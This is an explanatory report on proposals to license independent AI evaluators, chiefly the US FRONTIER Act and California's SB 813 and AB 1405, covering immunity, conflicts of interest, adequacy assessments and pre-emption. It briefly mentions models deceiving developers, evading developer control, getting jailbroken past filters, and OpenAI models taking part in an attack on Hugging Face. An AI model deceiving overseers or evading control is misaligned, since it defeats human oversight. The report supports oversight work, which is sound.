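# Licensing independent AI evaluators: legal immunity, conflicts of interest and government review of their independence

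## What independent AI evaluators do and what licensing would change

Independent AI evaluators are outside organisations that test AI companies' models or examine the companies' safety practices. Most of their work concerns the few companies that train the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the United States, these companies have mostly chosen their own evaluators and agreed the terms with them privately. Several states passed laws in 2026 that begin to regulate the work. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further by requiring evaluators to get a federal licence before judging whether the largest developers control severe risks well enough. It would also protect licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits if a catastrophe followed.

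Two definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) set the scope of the debate. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with help that is not publicly available; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or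 user. Biased hiring software and chatbots that give bad medical advice fall outside the definition, however much harm they do in total.

### What an evaluator does

Capability testing is the best-known part of the job. The evaluator gives the model tasks that test for abilities that could be dangerous, such as breaking into a simulated company network or finding the fault in a virology protocol. The evaluator also gives the model the tools a real attacker would have, then counts how often it succeeds. A high score is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety because the evaluator may have prompted the model badly or stopped too soon.

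When evaluators check safeguards, they assume the model has a dangerous ability and test whether an outsider could use it. They try to persuade the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, or to get past the filters that screen its answers. They may also check whether a thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers training produces, which anyone would need to run the model elsewhere.

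Other work is closer to an inspection. A developer's safety framework sets out which abilities the company regards as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do when a model has them. An evaluator can compare the framework with internal records and interview the staff who apply it. Evaluators also investigate incidents. After OpenAI models took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, the nonprofit METR investigated. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI for the company's models, and worked with a model from the same family as the one in the attack. An evaluator can depend heavily on the company it is examining, even when nobody has acted improperly.

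METR, based in Berkeley, California, is best known for measuring how long and complex a task AI agents can finish on their own. Apollo Research, in London, specialises in testing for deception, such as a model hiding what it is doing from its developer. SecureBio, in Massachusetts, builds tests of whether models can help with dangerous biology. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, does much of the same work. Two other American nonprofits, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Fathom, appear often in the debate but work mainly on policy. AVERI promotes auditing of frontier developers. Fathom promotes the idea of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are evaluators that a government has licensed or designated to assess AI developers or their systems.

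*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights nonprofit, gives two reasons for using outside evaluators. They could reduce the conflicts of interest in a purely internal review, and they bring in a wider range of expertise. But it also calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what their makers want to measure, and notes that there is little agreement on which risks matter most. This complicates licensing, because AI evaluation does not yet have a settled body of knowledge on which a government could examine applicants, as it can with structural engineers.

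### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

In a compliance audit, an auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework. Suppose the developer has committed in its framework to having staff ask each new model 200 questions about pathogens before release and having a senior manager sign off on the results. If the auditor finds the 200 answers and the signature, the company passes.

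In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The assessor asks whether those 200 questions could reveal a model that could help build a weapon, and whether anything would stop a user from getting that help. If the questions come from an undergraduate textbook, the same company fails this assessment. A developer with a weak framework can pass its compliance audit every year, probably more easily than a developer that promised more.

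The FRONTIER Act would use both. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, and the very largest would also have to retain an IVO for a continuing assessment of adequacy. For that assessment, the House bill treats mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. This would be hard for a testing organisation, which would have to estimate, at least roughly, the chance of a mass-casualty event and weigh it against, say, the value of faster drug discovery. Two competent evaluators with the same test results could disagree in good faith.

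Only the adequacy assessment would require a licence. The compliance auditor would have to demonstrate competence and have no financial interest in the developer, but would not need the government's permission. The bill also expects developers to explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to test models and safeguards, and developers could still choose anyone to do that testing.

### Registration, designation and licences

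Governments can recognise evaluators in stricter or looser ways, and people in the debate do not always keep the words apart.

Registration puts auditors on a public list so that people can see who is in business. In its simplest form, an auditor gives its name, address and line of work. California's AB 1405, enacted in 2026, is stricter and comes close to licensing. According to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, the law creates a state registry of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. CIO Dive reports that the registry also comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

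Designation is official recognition that an organisation meets a higher standard, and it can be added to a registration system. An earlier version of another California bill, SB 813, is an example. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a state commission would have written criteria for designating qualified auditors as IVOs. An auditor that was not designated would have stayed on the register.

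Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator would need a licence to produce the adequacy assessment that the law requires. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would grant licences after examining each applicant's methods, staff and independence. Unlicensed evaluators could still test models, publish their findings and carry out compliance audits. But a very large developer that relied on one for its adequacy assessment would be breaking the law, even if that evaluator was as skilled as a licensed one.

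The government could also revoke a licence. Fathom, which welcomed the bill, counts it as a merit that this could happen when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". The threat of revocation matters more if lawsuits can no longer punish bad work, so it is hard to settle licensing and immunity separately.

### Who can be sued

Suppose an evaluator passes a model after carelessly skipping a test that any competent evaluator would have run. Criminals then use the model to disable a hospital network, and patients die. If the patients' families sue the evaluator for negligence, they would generally have to show that it owed the patients a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable evaluator would have, and that this caused the deaths. Proving the duty alone could be difficult, because the evaluator never had any dealings with the patients.

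Immunity would end the families' case without any of that argument, because an immune defendant cannot be held liable even if it was plainly careless. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed IVOs immunity from claims over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury that an IVO caused by willful misconduct. Willful misconduct means intentional wrongdoing, a much higher bar than negligence, so an IVO that carelessly skipped the test would still be immune.

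Legislatures could choose milder protections. An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if the plaintiff's allegations are all true, but the defendant has to prove it. If a law made a valid pass from an IVO an affirmative defence, a developer that produced the pass and showed that it covered the model in question would win even if it had been careless. A rebuttable presumption is weaker still. The court would assume, for example, that a developer with a pass took reasonable care, and the plaintiff could overturn that assumption with evidence. In a negligence case the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption of care may add little unless the law also requires stronger evidence than usual.

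Each of these rules can benefit either the evaluator or the developer. Evaluator immunity means the evaluator cannot be sued over harm from a model it assessed, while developer protection is a legal benefit for the company whose model passed. If only the evaluator has immunity, the hospital patients' families can still sue the developer, which built the model and almost certainly has more money. If only the developer has protection, the families may be left with a claim against a small nonprofit that could never pay it.

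Protecting developers and giving evaluators immunity also create different incentives. If passing an evaluation helps a developer in court, the developer has a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Evaluator immunity does not give developers that reason, but it reduces evaluators' liability for careless work. It may also make them willing to take on work they would otherwise refuse as too dangerous.

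The immunity clause in the FRONTIER Act covers the IVO but not the developer. Other versions of the IVO idea offer developers legal benefits. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, companies volunteer for verification in return for a trusted signal and "the legal clarity that comes with it". An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a legal presumption in civil suits, according to LegiPlex's summary, *California Senate Bill SB813*. "Liability shield" could describe any of these proposals, so anyone arguing for or against such a shield needs to specify whom it would protect.

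### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors have long distinguished two senses of independence, and both apply to AI evaluators. An evaluator is independent in fact if nothing biases its judgement, and independent in appearance if an outsider who knew its circumstances would see no good reason to doubt its independence.

Independence in fact and independence in appearance can exist separately. A tester who owns shares in a developer might still write a harsh and accurate report on it, and would then be independent in fact but clearly not in appearance. Another tester might own no shares, satisfy every disclosure rule, and still soften a finding because she hopes the developer will hire her next year. A regulator can judge appearance from records such as contracts, shareholdings and job histories, but it can usually only infer independence in fact, because that depends on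 the tester's state of mind.

It also matters whom the evaluator is independent from. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as requiring IVOs to remain independent of the entities they assess. The FRONTIER Act would require independence from the AI industry as a whole. An evaluator that assesses one developer but depends on fees from that developer's rivals might well meet the first requirement but would have more trouble meeting the second. Much of the existing field would also have trouble if regulators read the phrase strictly, because people who know how to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them.

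### The questions in dispute, and the position in December 2026

Governments first have to decide whether to license evaluators at all, given how unsettled the evaluators' methods are. If they choose to license them, legislators have to decide whether a licence should bring immunity from lawsuits. Whatever they decide, someone has to be able to tell whether the evaluators are independent. The FRONTIER Act would give part of that task to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, would report every year on the market for IVOs, how independent they are from the AI industry and what threatens that independence.

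The FRONTIER Act is not law. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). OpenAI, which the bill would regulate, has endorsed it, as CBS News reported in September in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, as Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) note in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*.

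The states have moved faster:

- **California:** Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, the approval date in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It sets up a voluntary system of IVOs, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to certify the organisations. He signed AB 1405, the auditor registry, the same day.
- **Illinois:** SB 315, enacted in 2026, obliges frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year.
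- **Virginia:** HB 797, also from 2026, directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a bill, which legislators could take up in early 2027.

The FRONTIER Act may undo some of this, because it contains a pre-emption clause that would displace state laws on the same subject. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which explains the bill on its sponsors' behalf, lists three of the clause's targets: the Illinois law and two earlier laws on frontier AI safety, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

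## How the FRONTIER Act would license evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would require only the biggest AI companies to use a licensed evaluator. The version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives sorts frontier developers into tiers by revenue and spending, and a company in a higher tier also has all the duties of the tiers below it.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model by the day it releases the model. It would also have to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. A developer would count as large if, together with its affiliates, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire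 an outside compliance auditor every year. A developer that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period would count as very large and would have to retain a licensed IVO.

The requirement applies only to companies that meet both figures. A start-up that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $3 billion in three years would not need an IVO, however dangerous its models were. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must review the thresholds at least every two years but can only raise them. If better training methods let a company match a covered model with a tenth of the computing, the new model could fall below the 10²⁶ threshold, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

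The unlicensed compliance auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The developer can pay the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, explains any material departures and examines its internal controls.

### Getting a licence

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules, after a period of public comment. An applicant would then submit a plan covering:

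- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use to judge a developer's safeguards;
- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had taken it;
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models change;
- the qualifications of its staff, and any subcontractors it wants to use.

Subcontracting could be important because few organisations can test equally well for biological weapons, cyberattacks and deception. An accounting firm could hold the licence and hire specialists for each kind of test. The specialists would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and the firm would remain responsible for the whole assessment.

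Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The bill does not define independence and leaves the details to the licensing rules, which must require IVOs to report their funding sources and audit their own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest. The bill bars only compliance auditors from charging fees that depend on the result, so the Under Secretary would have to write any similar ban for IVOs.

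The Under Secretary must also find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve acceptable risk mitigation. Read literally, no plan could meet this requirement, because an evaluator can test safeguards and recommend repairs but only the developer can make them. An Under Secretary who applied the literal reading could refuse every applicant. A more practical official would probably ask whether the plan was likely to catch serious problems, which is a much looser standard.

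Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks could advise on granting and revoking licences. The Under Secretary would decide how to form the panels and would not have to follow their advice. The bill does not require panel members to be independent of the industry, although the rules could require it.

The bill sets no expiry date for licences. Unless the rules add one, an IVO would keep its licence until the Under Secretary found a reason to revoke it.

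### The test an IVO applies

The bill defines acceptable risk mitigation as a model's anticipated benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, but it leaves the IVO to decide how to compare the two. One way is to multiply the probability of a disaster by the size of the loss. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss is $1 billion, and the model passes if its expected benefits are worth more than that. But the bill does not prescribe this method, and an IVO could reasonably give extra weight to very large losses. The bill also leaves the IVO to choose the period over which to count benefits and losses, what value to put on a death, and whether to count the developer's own profits as a benefit.

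The choice of method matters because simple multiplication allows more danger the more useful a model is, and frontier models may be very valuable. Suppose the model in the example is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits. It would pass with any chance of disaster below 20%, which few people would call acceptable.

Cheap precautions also don't count for or against a developer under the definition. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%, saving $900 million in expected losses. In a negligence case, leaving it out would be good evidence of carelessness. Under the bill's definition, the developer passes without it, because $20 billion already exceeds the $1 billion in expected losses. The IVO could still mention the safeguard, but its report only has to recommend actions necessary to reach the acceptable level.

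The Under Secretary could narrow this discretion by setting minimum requirements for assessments or by rejecting plans with weak methods. The Under Secretary does not have to impose one common method, and supporters see this as a strength. Fathom praises the bill for licensing competing organisations and letting them improve their methods, instead of fixing one kind of test in law. That seems right for a young field, but a developer could then compare the approved methods and hire the IVO whose method tends to produce the lowest estimates of risk.

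### From the first report to an emergency order

The duty to retain an IVO might take years to begin. A very large developer has one year to retain one after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with capacity to take on the work. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the rules would be due by the end of June. If the first licence followed at the end of 2027, developers would have until the end of 2028 to retain an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until the middle of 2029. The bill sets no deadline for granting that first licence, and the duty would never begin if no licence were granted.

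Once hired, the IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. It sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot hold back a bad result, although nothing prevents the IVO from showing the developer a draft first. The report describes the methods used, any limits on the IVO's work, the weaknesses it found and the corrective actions it recommends. The IVO's lead assessor signs the report and certifies that it is accurate, omits nothing material and comes from an organisation free of conflicts of interest.

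The developer has 14 days, until 15 March, to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days, until 22 March, to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough. By 31 March, 30 days after receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary its own account of the findings, including the IVO's opinion. By the same date, it must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report.

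The developer does not have to follow the recommendations. If the IVO concludes on 22 March that the company's plans are inadequate, the company must pass that opinion on, but nothing in section 5 of the bill forbids it to release the model or keep running it. The licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", and the Under Secretary might try to use that phrase to force developers to fix problems. But the phrase appears in a list of rules about IVOs, so a developer could argue that it applies only to IVOs.

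The assessments also follow their own timetable rather than the developer's release schedule, so a company could launch a much more capable model in April when the next regular report is not due until September. Two provisions partly fill this gap. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident or a substantial change to a model. The IVO must also send a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, that its past recommendations are no longer enough, or that something the developer told the government is no longer accurate. The developer then has seven days to reply to the IVO, and the IVO has seven more to give its opinion. The reply and the opinion must both reach the Under Secretary within 21 days of the developer receiving the report.

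If the IVO concludes that a model's failings pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the IVO reaches that conclusion, not when it first sees an alarming test result, so a cautious IVO could spend weeks on further tests without breaking the rule. "Imminent" means "present or impending", and the bill gives no number of days or weeks.

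The Secretary would not have to act on a referral, but could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding, last 90 days and be renewable only with a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the provisional order, and could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

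### Access and publication

A very large developer must give its IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment. Refusing could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. The developer may impose security and confidentiality rules, but they must be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report must describe any material limits on its access.

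This access clause does not mention model weights or versions of a model with the safeguards switched off. Evaluators often want versions without safeguards, because the safeguards may block an answer about pathogens that the model could otherwise give. An IVO that asked for such a version would have to argue that access to it was reasonably necessary.

The public would see less, because developers can redact trade secrets, cybersecurity details, personal information and anything that would endanger public safety or national security, so far as reasonably necessary. They can also redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could remove a great deal, because an adequacy assessment is largely about whether those mechanisms work. The published version has to describe and justify each kind of redaction. If a redaction looks too broad, the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating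 state attorney general can ask for a review, which the Under Secretary conducts within 30 days. Journalists and outside researchers cannot ask for a review, and they cannot request the report under the Freedom of Information Act because the bill exempts IVO reports from it.

The publication rule covers only the regular reports. Supplemental reports, in which an IVO withdraws an earlier favourable finding, go to the Under Secretary, the developer and any state attorneys general who have opted in. A reader could therefore find a favourable report on a company's website without knowing that the IVO had since withdrawn its finding.

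### Losing a licence

The bill lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence, and the licensing rules could add more. An IVO would lose its licence if its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate, if it departed from the plan badly enough to impair its work, or if it broke any of its obligations in section 5. It would also lose its licence if a material change compromised its independence, presumably including the sale of a stake to an AI developer. Even an IVO that had done nothing wrong would lose its licence if technology had made its methods obsolete.

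The harshest ground for revocation is that models the IVO verified fail, or have failed, to achieve acceptable risk mitigation. The Under Secretary must then revoke the licence, even if there was no disaster and the IVO was not careless. To keep its licence, the IVO must demonstrate that it reported the flaw and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't carry out the fix, not because of any shortcoming in the IVO's own work.

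Suppose an IVO reports that users can get round a model's biology filter, and recommends retraining the filter. The developer does nothing, and the Under Secretary later finds the model's safeguards unacceptable. The IVO keeps its licence if retraining would have worked. But it would lose its licence if the developer had retrained the filter exactly as advised and users still got round it, or if the IVO had run the best available tests and missed a weakness that nobody had thought of.

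This rule gives IVOs a strong reason to look hard for problems. It also rewards them for reporting every weakness they can imagine, so serious warnings could get lost among trivial ones. It is somewhat unclear when the rule applies, because the bill does not define "verified" and IVOs assess a company's framework and safeguards without certifying individual models. An IVO facing revocation could argue that it had never verified the model in question.

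An Under Secretary might also hesitate to revoke a licence. If only two or three IVOs were licensed, revoking one licence could leave a very large developer without an assessor, and the bill has no rule for that situation.

Section 5 forbids an IVO to knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission in a report or opinion, but the only sanction the bill states for an IVO that does so is the loss of its licence. The civil penalties that follow apply only to developers. A very large developer that misled the government in its reply to an assessment could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The general federal law against false statements to government agencies might still apply to a dishonest IVO. Injured people could also sue it, but only under the immunity clause's narrow exception for willful misconduct.

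### What changed after the June draft

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader proposal. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that proposal in June as a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which also covered jobs, education, fraud and research. Section 112 of the draft contained most of the licensing system, including the benefit-and-risk test and immunity for IVOs, but the sponsors changed several important parts for the FRONTIER Act.

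| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants licences | Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Which frontier developers need an IVO | Those with over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Those with over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |
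| The IVO's job | Compliance audit and adequacy assessment | Adequacy assessment only |
| When the duty starts | One year after enactment | At the earliest, one year after the first available IVO gets a licence |
| Imminent danger | Referral to federal and state attorneys general within 7 days | Referral to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours |
| Licence safe if the IVO had flagged the flaw | No | Yes, if the developer's inaction caused the failure |
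| Publication of IVO reports | Government summaries of combined findings | Developer publishes a summary and redacted copy |
| Money for the licensing office | $100 million a year authorised for 2027–2029, plus fees | No sum authorised |
| Duration | Three years | No end date |

Some of these changes make the system more practical. The June draft would have required developers to have a licensed IVO within a year even if none existed, and an IVO could have lost its licence because a developer ignored its warnings. Publishing individual reports also clearly benefits outsiders.

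Other changes weaken it. The July bill creates a new official with a difficult technical job but authorises no money for the office. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers for the cost of keeping the register, but not for licensing IVOs. Under the June draft an IVO had to judge risk mitigation separately for each category of catastrophic risk, such as weapons assistance or loss of control. The July bill drops that requirement, so an IVO could offset a high risk in one category against low risks in the others.

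The July bill also leaves out the protection for whistleblowers. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office explains that employees who suffered retaliation for reporting violations of federal AI law could have got their jobs back with double back pay. An IVO would often depend on such employees to learn whether a developer has hidden something.

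### State laws the bill would displace

Section 9 of the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. The bill does not name the California, New York and Illinois laws that Rep. Trahan's office lists as targets. A state defending its law could argue that an obligation already in force is not "new", but the ban on enforcement suggests that the bill covers existing laws too.

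States would keep their generally applicable laws, which should include ordinary negligence claims against developers. They could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own AI purchases. California's registry of AI auditors might also survive, because it places duties on auditors and the clause protects only developers. The state's voluntary IVO system under SB 813 might survive for a similar reason, since it does not oblige any developer to take part.

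The clause would bar states from requiring any company that builds or owns an AI model to undergo an audit aimed at catastrophic risk, but the federal audit applies only to large developers. A company that had spent $900 million training a frontier model would therefore face neither kind of audit.

In return, state attorneys general who opt in would receive incident reports and IVO reports. They could also sue developers for the bill's penalties, unless the US Attorney General was already suing over the same violations.

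The June draft would have displaced any state law specifically regulating the development of AI models, but only for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* warned that many state laws do not clearly separate development from deployment, so courts might struggle to tell which ones still applied. The July bill avoids much of that problem by listing the subjects on which it displaces state law, but the displacement has no end date. Pre-emption is a sensitive issue in Congress. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

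### Supporters, critics and progress

In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican sponsoring the bill with Obernolte, argues that it is targeted because it focuses on a "handful of companies". Obernolte says it would give developers clear rules while protecting Americans from catastrophic risk.

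OpenAI's support for the bill is qualified. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers in September that the company supported the proposal for independent audits, which CBS News describes as support for "parts of" the bill. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

Most of the organised criticism came in response to the June draft, before the July bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that labour unions and consumer advocates objected. The July bill may answer some of their concerns, because it expressly preserves state consumer protection law on the use of AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the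 draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill's higher revenue threshold would probably not reassure that group, although the emergency orders might.

Criticism of the July text has been milder. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls it a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years, but this requirement does not make developers record their decisions as they make them.

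As of 9 September, LegiScan listed no action on the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives after its referral to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. The science committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That bill would write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it.

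## What the states have enacted or considered

By December 2026, California, Illinois and Virginia had passed laws on AI evaluators, Ohio had little time left to pass its licensing bill, and Connecticut had taken up a pilot programme. The longest debate was in California, mostly over whether a developer should be harder to sue if its model had passed an evaluation.

### The dispute over developer protection in California

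California's SB 813 originally concerned how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records, according to the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a page in the news outlet's database of bills. In March 2025 its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), an early name for IVOs. The state Attorney General would designate MROs to certify AI models and applications. Fathom, an outside group, sponsored the bill, which in California means promoting a bill that a legislator carries.

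Certification would have been voluntary and would have given companies an affirmative defence. If a model was certified when the harm occurred, the defence would have defeated any claim for injury or property damage, except a claim of intentional misconduct. Companies other than developers could have used it too, such as a taxi company that bought certified driving software.

*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 29 April, called the bill's protection from liability "near total immunity". It gave the hypothetical example of a company that noticed serious faults in its certified driving software, put the cars on the road anyway and killed a pedestrian. In that case, the pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the developer.

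Staff objected mainly to the bill's incentives. A company that hears of a possible fault normally has a reason to investigate, because ignoring the warning would look negligent in court. Under the bill, a certified company might avoid investigating, since evidence of what it knew could help a plaintiff prove intentional misconduct. Staff also expected MROs to attract clients by lowering their standards, and doubted that the Attorney General could supervise them.

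Three advocacy groups, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity, asked McNerney to remove the protection. They pointed out that a developer would keep its defence even while the Attorney General was trying to revoke its certifier's designation. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed a good safety standard. If so, the defence would have mattered most when the certifier's standard was poor.

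Industry groups also opposed the bill, although AI companies stood to gain from the defence. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill's terms were vague and that the Attorney General's office lacked the necessary technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade association, worried that MROs would leave out people from industry.

A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought conventional regulators could not keep up with AI. A voluntary system has to offer companies some incentive, but the committee's staff suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough. Fathom also had its own interest in the bill because it hoped to become an MRO. It told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify.

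McNerney agreed to weaken the defence to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. Only developers could use it, and a plaintiff could overcome it with admissible evidence to the contrary. This removed most of the benefit, since a plaintiff alleging negligence needs such evidence anyway. The developer's care is often irrelevant to a claim that a product was defective. The committee then approved the bill by 10 votes to 0, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

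BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* (2026) shows that McNerney amended the bill on 5 January 2026 to remove all legal protection for developers, including the presumption. The amendments also replaced MROs with IVOs and moved the power to designate them from the Attorney General to a new state commission. The most likely reason for removing the protection is pressure from the advocacy groups, which had wanted it gone and not just softened. McNerney had also promised in 2025 to spare developers "endless red tape", but he left that promise out of his 2026 statement to an Assembly committee.

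Secondary accounts of SB 813 disagree about its legal protection partly because they describe different versions of the bill. In April 2025 the bill offered something close to immunity, that summer it offered a presumption of care, and in February 2026 it offered neither.

The last change came in July 2026, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) added a rule for lawsuits over harm from AI. Under the rule, the fact that an audit has followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a developer can show the jury a good audit and still lose. The Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already do roughly this without a new law.

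### What SB 813 requires

The final act also drops the commission. In the June 2026 version, the commission's seven members would have written minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for models that went well beyond compliance. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final act instead gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, and requires it to draw on standards that others have written. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Assembly passed this version by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August and the Senate by 39 to 0.

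By 1 January 2028 the agency must:

- decide what applicants have to submit, including their qualifications, benchmarks and methods;
- write criteria for designating IVOs, which must at least consider their skill in assessing risk, their staff, their conflicts of interest and their independence from the companies they assess;
- write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a misleading report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

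The deadline applies only to these rules. The act sets no date for designating the first IVO and provides no funding. Earlier versions let the state charge IVOs fees to cover its costs, but the version GovBuddy reproduces as signed does not. The agency may therefore issue the rules on time and still have nobody to process applications.

An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. It must also have no "operational or management dependence" on the company, which doesn't obviously rule out financial dependence. An IVO that earned 80% of its income from one developer could argue that it qualified. But the agency must also consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgement, and could set a limit on that basis. Before it decides, the agency must consult working groups that include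 both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its methods and on any changes in its funding or governance that bear on its independence, starting a year after its designation. The January 2026 version would also have required IVOs to report whether existing safeguards were adequate to the risks. The signed act omits that requirement, so legislators may not learn what IVOs find.

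The act's rule on lawsuits covers audits that follow a standard "identified under this chapter", but the agency has to publish only its own requirements and criteria, not a list of approved standards. Lawyers may therefore have to argue about whether a particular audit qualifies.

### California's registry of auditors

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates a different and probably larger group. Under the signed text, published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it assesses internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

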